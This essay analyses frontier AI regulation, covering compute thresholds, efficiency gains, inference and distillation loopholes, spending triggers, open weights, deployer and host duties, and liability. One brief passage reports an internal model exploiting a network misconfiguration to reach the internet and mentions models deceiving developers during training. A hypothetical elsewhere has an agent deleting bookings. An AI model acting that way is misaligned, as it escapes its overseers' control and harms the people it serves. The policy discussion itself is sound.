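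The table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. Renting chips like the one described earlier to perform that many operations costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour.

| Yearly factor r | Operations needed after three years | Chip rental at today's price | Time for the need to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $17 million | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | 2.1 years |
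| 10 | 10²³ | $139,000 | 1 year |
| 50 | 8 × 10²⁰ | $1,100 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe, and even the third is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also estimates about 10, but its individual results range from 2 to 400, and it calls its method "quite unreliable". Ho thinks much of the saving comes from better data, including the output of stronger models, which must first be trained. Some improvements also work best at large scale. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A small developer may therefore gain less than the averages suggest.

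Even at r = 3, though, within a few years a threshold written into a statute can miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that the method would fail altogether if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The training compute of the largest models has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those models will be ordinary for their time.

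Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. After a series of workshops in 2023, Toner and Fist distinguished models at the cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. A threshold meant to capture cutting-edge models has to rise as the frontier advances, while one meant to capture models above that risk level has to fall as training becomes more efficient, so a single threshold cannot do both.

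Maldonado suggests a federal definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and that officials would update regularly. This would address the danger more directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The American policy on pathogen research has a similar weakness, because researchers are the first to predict what their own experiments will produce.

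### What training compute leaves out

In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. The same model does better on many tasks with more time to think, but this uses inference compute, which the thresholds don't count. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations but beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that matched larger reasoning models using a new inference technique.

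Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because the state laws count the compute it uses but treat every operation alike. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that different kinds of training add different amounts of capability for the same compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its initial training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI putting more effort into the later stages of training, on a smaller model.

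Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Training compute is in effect a process trigger, like the technique used to breed a crop, so a law that relies on it can treat two equally capable models differently because of how their developers made them. Under the American state laws, a developer who distils a model is in much the same position as the grass breeder who switched to a gene gun.

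A group of models can also be more capable than any one of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask why a hundred small models working together should count as less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

There are also disputes over which operations to count. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the training that produces its final model and 3 × 10²⁵ on branches it abandons. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but a law with a 10²⁶ threshold covers the model only if the abandoned work counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting it, because developers could otherwise hide much of their work. Counting would be harder still for a model that continues to learn from its customers, since every conversation might count as training. Toner and Fist expected developers to game the count, citing American bank customers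 who split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

Training compute still has some use as a regulatory measure. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most impressive results from added tools and software still depended on models at or near the frontier. Ansari, who wants rules on inference, would keep training-compute thresholds as an initial screen.

### Where the encryption comparison fails

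Key-length and compute thresholds both lose their meaning as technology improves, and compute thresholds may do so faster. If search speed doubles every 18 months, a key loses two-thirds of a bit of protection a year. At r = 10, a compute threshold loses the equivalent of 3.3 bits a year.

A key-length limit capped the strength of encryption that companies could ordinarily export, whereas a compute threshold determines when a developer's duties begin. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can still sell it, as long as it publishes the required documents and reports incidents. If the threshold is wrong, some companies do unnecessary paperwork and some dangerous models go unexamined. But customers are not forced to use a weak product, and no lasting weakness is left in software, as happened with export-grade encryption. The 56-bit threshold in today's export law is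 a closer precedent, because it mainly determines which products need classification. The old key-length limits would be a better guide to a law that banned training above a certain amount of compute.

When faster computers made the permitted encryption too weak, officials could raise the limit, which exporters wanted. AI regulators face the opposite problem, because better algorithms make the exempt models too strong. To keep covering the same capabilities, they would have to lower their threshold and impose duties on companies that had none. NIH easily relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA because researchers welcomed each change. A regulator trying to tighten a threshold should expect more resistance, even if it has the power to act alone.

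### How the company trigger copes with hard cases

The spending trigger is almost bound to miss cheap replication. If r is 10, a capability that costs $139 million in computing today will cost $139,000 in three years, and few of those who can afford that will be spending $1 billion a year on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies will still create distinctive risks that need their own regime. For dangerous models behind the frontier, they admit, "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure and, if only a manageable number of firms can build such models, creating a second company-based regime. They worry that restrictions on possessing models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

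Smaller firms can fall below the spending test even when they train frontier models. At the prices above, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, so a company with modest staff costs could train a model several times above the state threshold without meeting the test. The argument for a high figure is that it spares start-ups and concentrates scarce government expertise on the largest developers. Lawmakers could lower the figure or add an alternative compute test. A compute test would bring back some of the counting problems, but only for companies below the spending limit.

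A large developer might divide its research budget among several subsidiaries to avoid being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that a sham would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. This is convincing for companies under common ownership, but less so if one independent company does the initial training and another does the reinforcement learning, because each might spend too little to be covered.

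The entity-based approach has an advantage against theft because a duty on the company can cover all its secrets and the staff who handle them, while a rule about models may not cover a stolen algorithm. But once a thief has the weights, better security at the company no longer helps.

Publishing the weights has a similar effect, except that the developer chooses to do it. The law can require tests before publication, but the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards. Users can also train the model further to remove its safeguards. Goemans and colleagues list open weights among the main limitations of entity-based governance.

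More inference could make open weights either less or more worrying. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* predicts that they will matter somewhat less if models need a lot of computing power to work well. Goemans and colleagues fear that extra inference will help open models catch up with the closed ones that companies can monitor. Both effects are plausible, because a lone criminal with the weights might not be able to afford the chips, but a well-funded group could.

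The dispute became heated in July 2026 after the release of Kimi, an open-weight Chinese model. Ball, who now works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier development. OpenAI competes with such models, but his argument does not depend on that. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that the conduct the American government complained of was fraudulent access to other companies' models and chip smuggling, neither of which requires open weights. That is a good reason to punish fraud and smuggling directly, but doing so does not address misuse by someone who lawfully downloads a model and uses it in private.

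An American statute could apply a spending test to foreign developers, such as the company behind Kimi, but officials would struggle to check their accounts or inspect their laboratories.

### Duties for buyers, deployers and hosts

Because foreign developers still want customers, a government could influence them by regulating the businesses that buy their models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government, and that commercial buyers face penalties for using unregistered ones. Employers must already make a similar check that a new employee may legally work. Officials could suspend a dangerous model's registration to quickly cut it off from lawful business customers. The buyer would be responsible for checking the product, unlike in gun sales, where the seller checks the buyer. The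 scheme would do little about individuals who run downloaded models at home.

Firms that deploy AI agents could have duties similar to those in the trading rules. Suppose a manufacturer lets an agent order its supplies. The firm could first test the agent with simulated suppliers and without access to its real accounts. It could then cap each order at $10,000 and each day's spending at $50,000, in software that the agent cannot change. A kill function would cancel pending orders and withdraw the agent's access to the accounts but, as in trading, it could not undo completed purchases.

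These limits would work however the agent reached its decisions, because the firm can count orders and money. They are much less useful against a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, since one answer may be enough to cause harm. The kill function also works only on systems the firm controls. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered models a developer directly controlled, so it left out copies on other people's computers.

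Companies that host models could check their customers, much as DNA suppliers do. Goemans and colleagues think several weak signals would work best together. For example, if an unverified customer suddenly uses a huge amount of inference and software flags the content as possible pathogen research, the host could inspect the records. The same activity from a verified vaccine laboratory might need no further review.

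This would be harder than screening DNA. A host may receive vast numbers of small requests from other programs, and a careful customer could divide a project among several hosts. Privacy law and confidential contracts also limit what hosts can read. Ansari finds that the basic technology for 15 of 20 possible controls on inference is already in commercial use. But the controls depend on a cooperative deployer and a user of limited skill, and none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

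### Risks that arise before deployment

Controls on customers come too late for some risks. A model may learn to deceive its developer during training. Spies may steal it before release, or an employee may sabotage the systems meant to contain it. Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that in September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. Checks on customers could not have helped, because no customer was involved. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

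Laws based on use could cover some of these risks if they treated a developer's internal use of a model as deployment. The developer would then have a duty to test and limit the model before giving it access to research tools. But these laws would still apply too late to cover failures during training, where the case for duties on developers is strongest.

Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, considers security rules for training the least controversial of the current proposals. He is less sure about requiring companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to help build its successor, because someone has to decide what counts as safe enough.

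### Dividing liability between developer and deployer

Suppose a travel company builds an agent on another firm's model, and the agent deletes thousands of bookings. *Responsibility follows control* would hold each party responsible for the choices it controlled. The model's developer would be at fault if the agent ignored a clear instruction and the developer should have tested for that failure. The travel company would be at fault if it let the agent delete records without a person's approval. A user who deliberately tricked the agent would also bear responsibility. A court might well find several of them at fault.

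The component parts doctrine in American law offers a partial model. The maker of a part is generally liable only if the part was defective or the maker was substantially involved in building it into the final product. This works for a brake pad, which an expert can remove and examine. But a company that gives an AI model further training changes the component itself, as Wang and colleagues point out. Courts could instead let the victim recover from any company in the chain and leave the companies to divide the cost. Victims would have an easier case, but a powerful developer might use its contracts to pass the cost on to smaller deployers.

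Ball has proposed a way for developers to avoid some of these claims. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, a developer that chose to meet the standards of a government-licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse. Unlike AI developers under this proposal, gun manufacturers did not have to meet a new safety standard to get broad protection in 2005. The value of the arrangement would depend on the standards, which private bodies might weaken to compete for developers' business. Lorica mentions a similar danger in AI testing, citing the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to risky securities while being paid by the banks selling them.

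Liability is least useful for the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent. Compensation cannot reverse a pandemic, and a company cannot pay out more than its assets and insurance. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could not cover a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a judgment larger than it could pay would give it little extra reason for care. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price the risk, but they have almost no history of such losses. If a model's weights are open, the person who removed its safeguards may be impossible to find, and the developer can argue that it lost control of the model long before the harm occurred.
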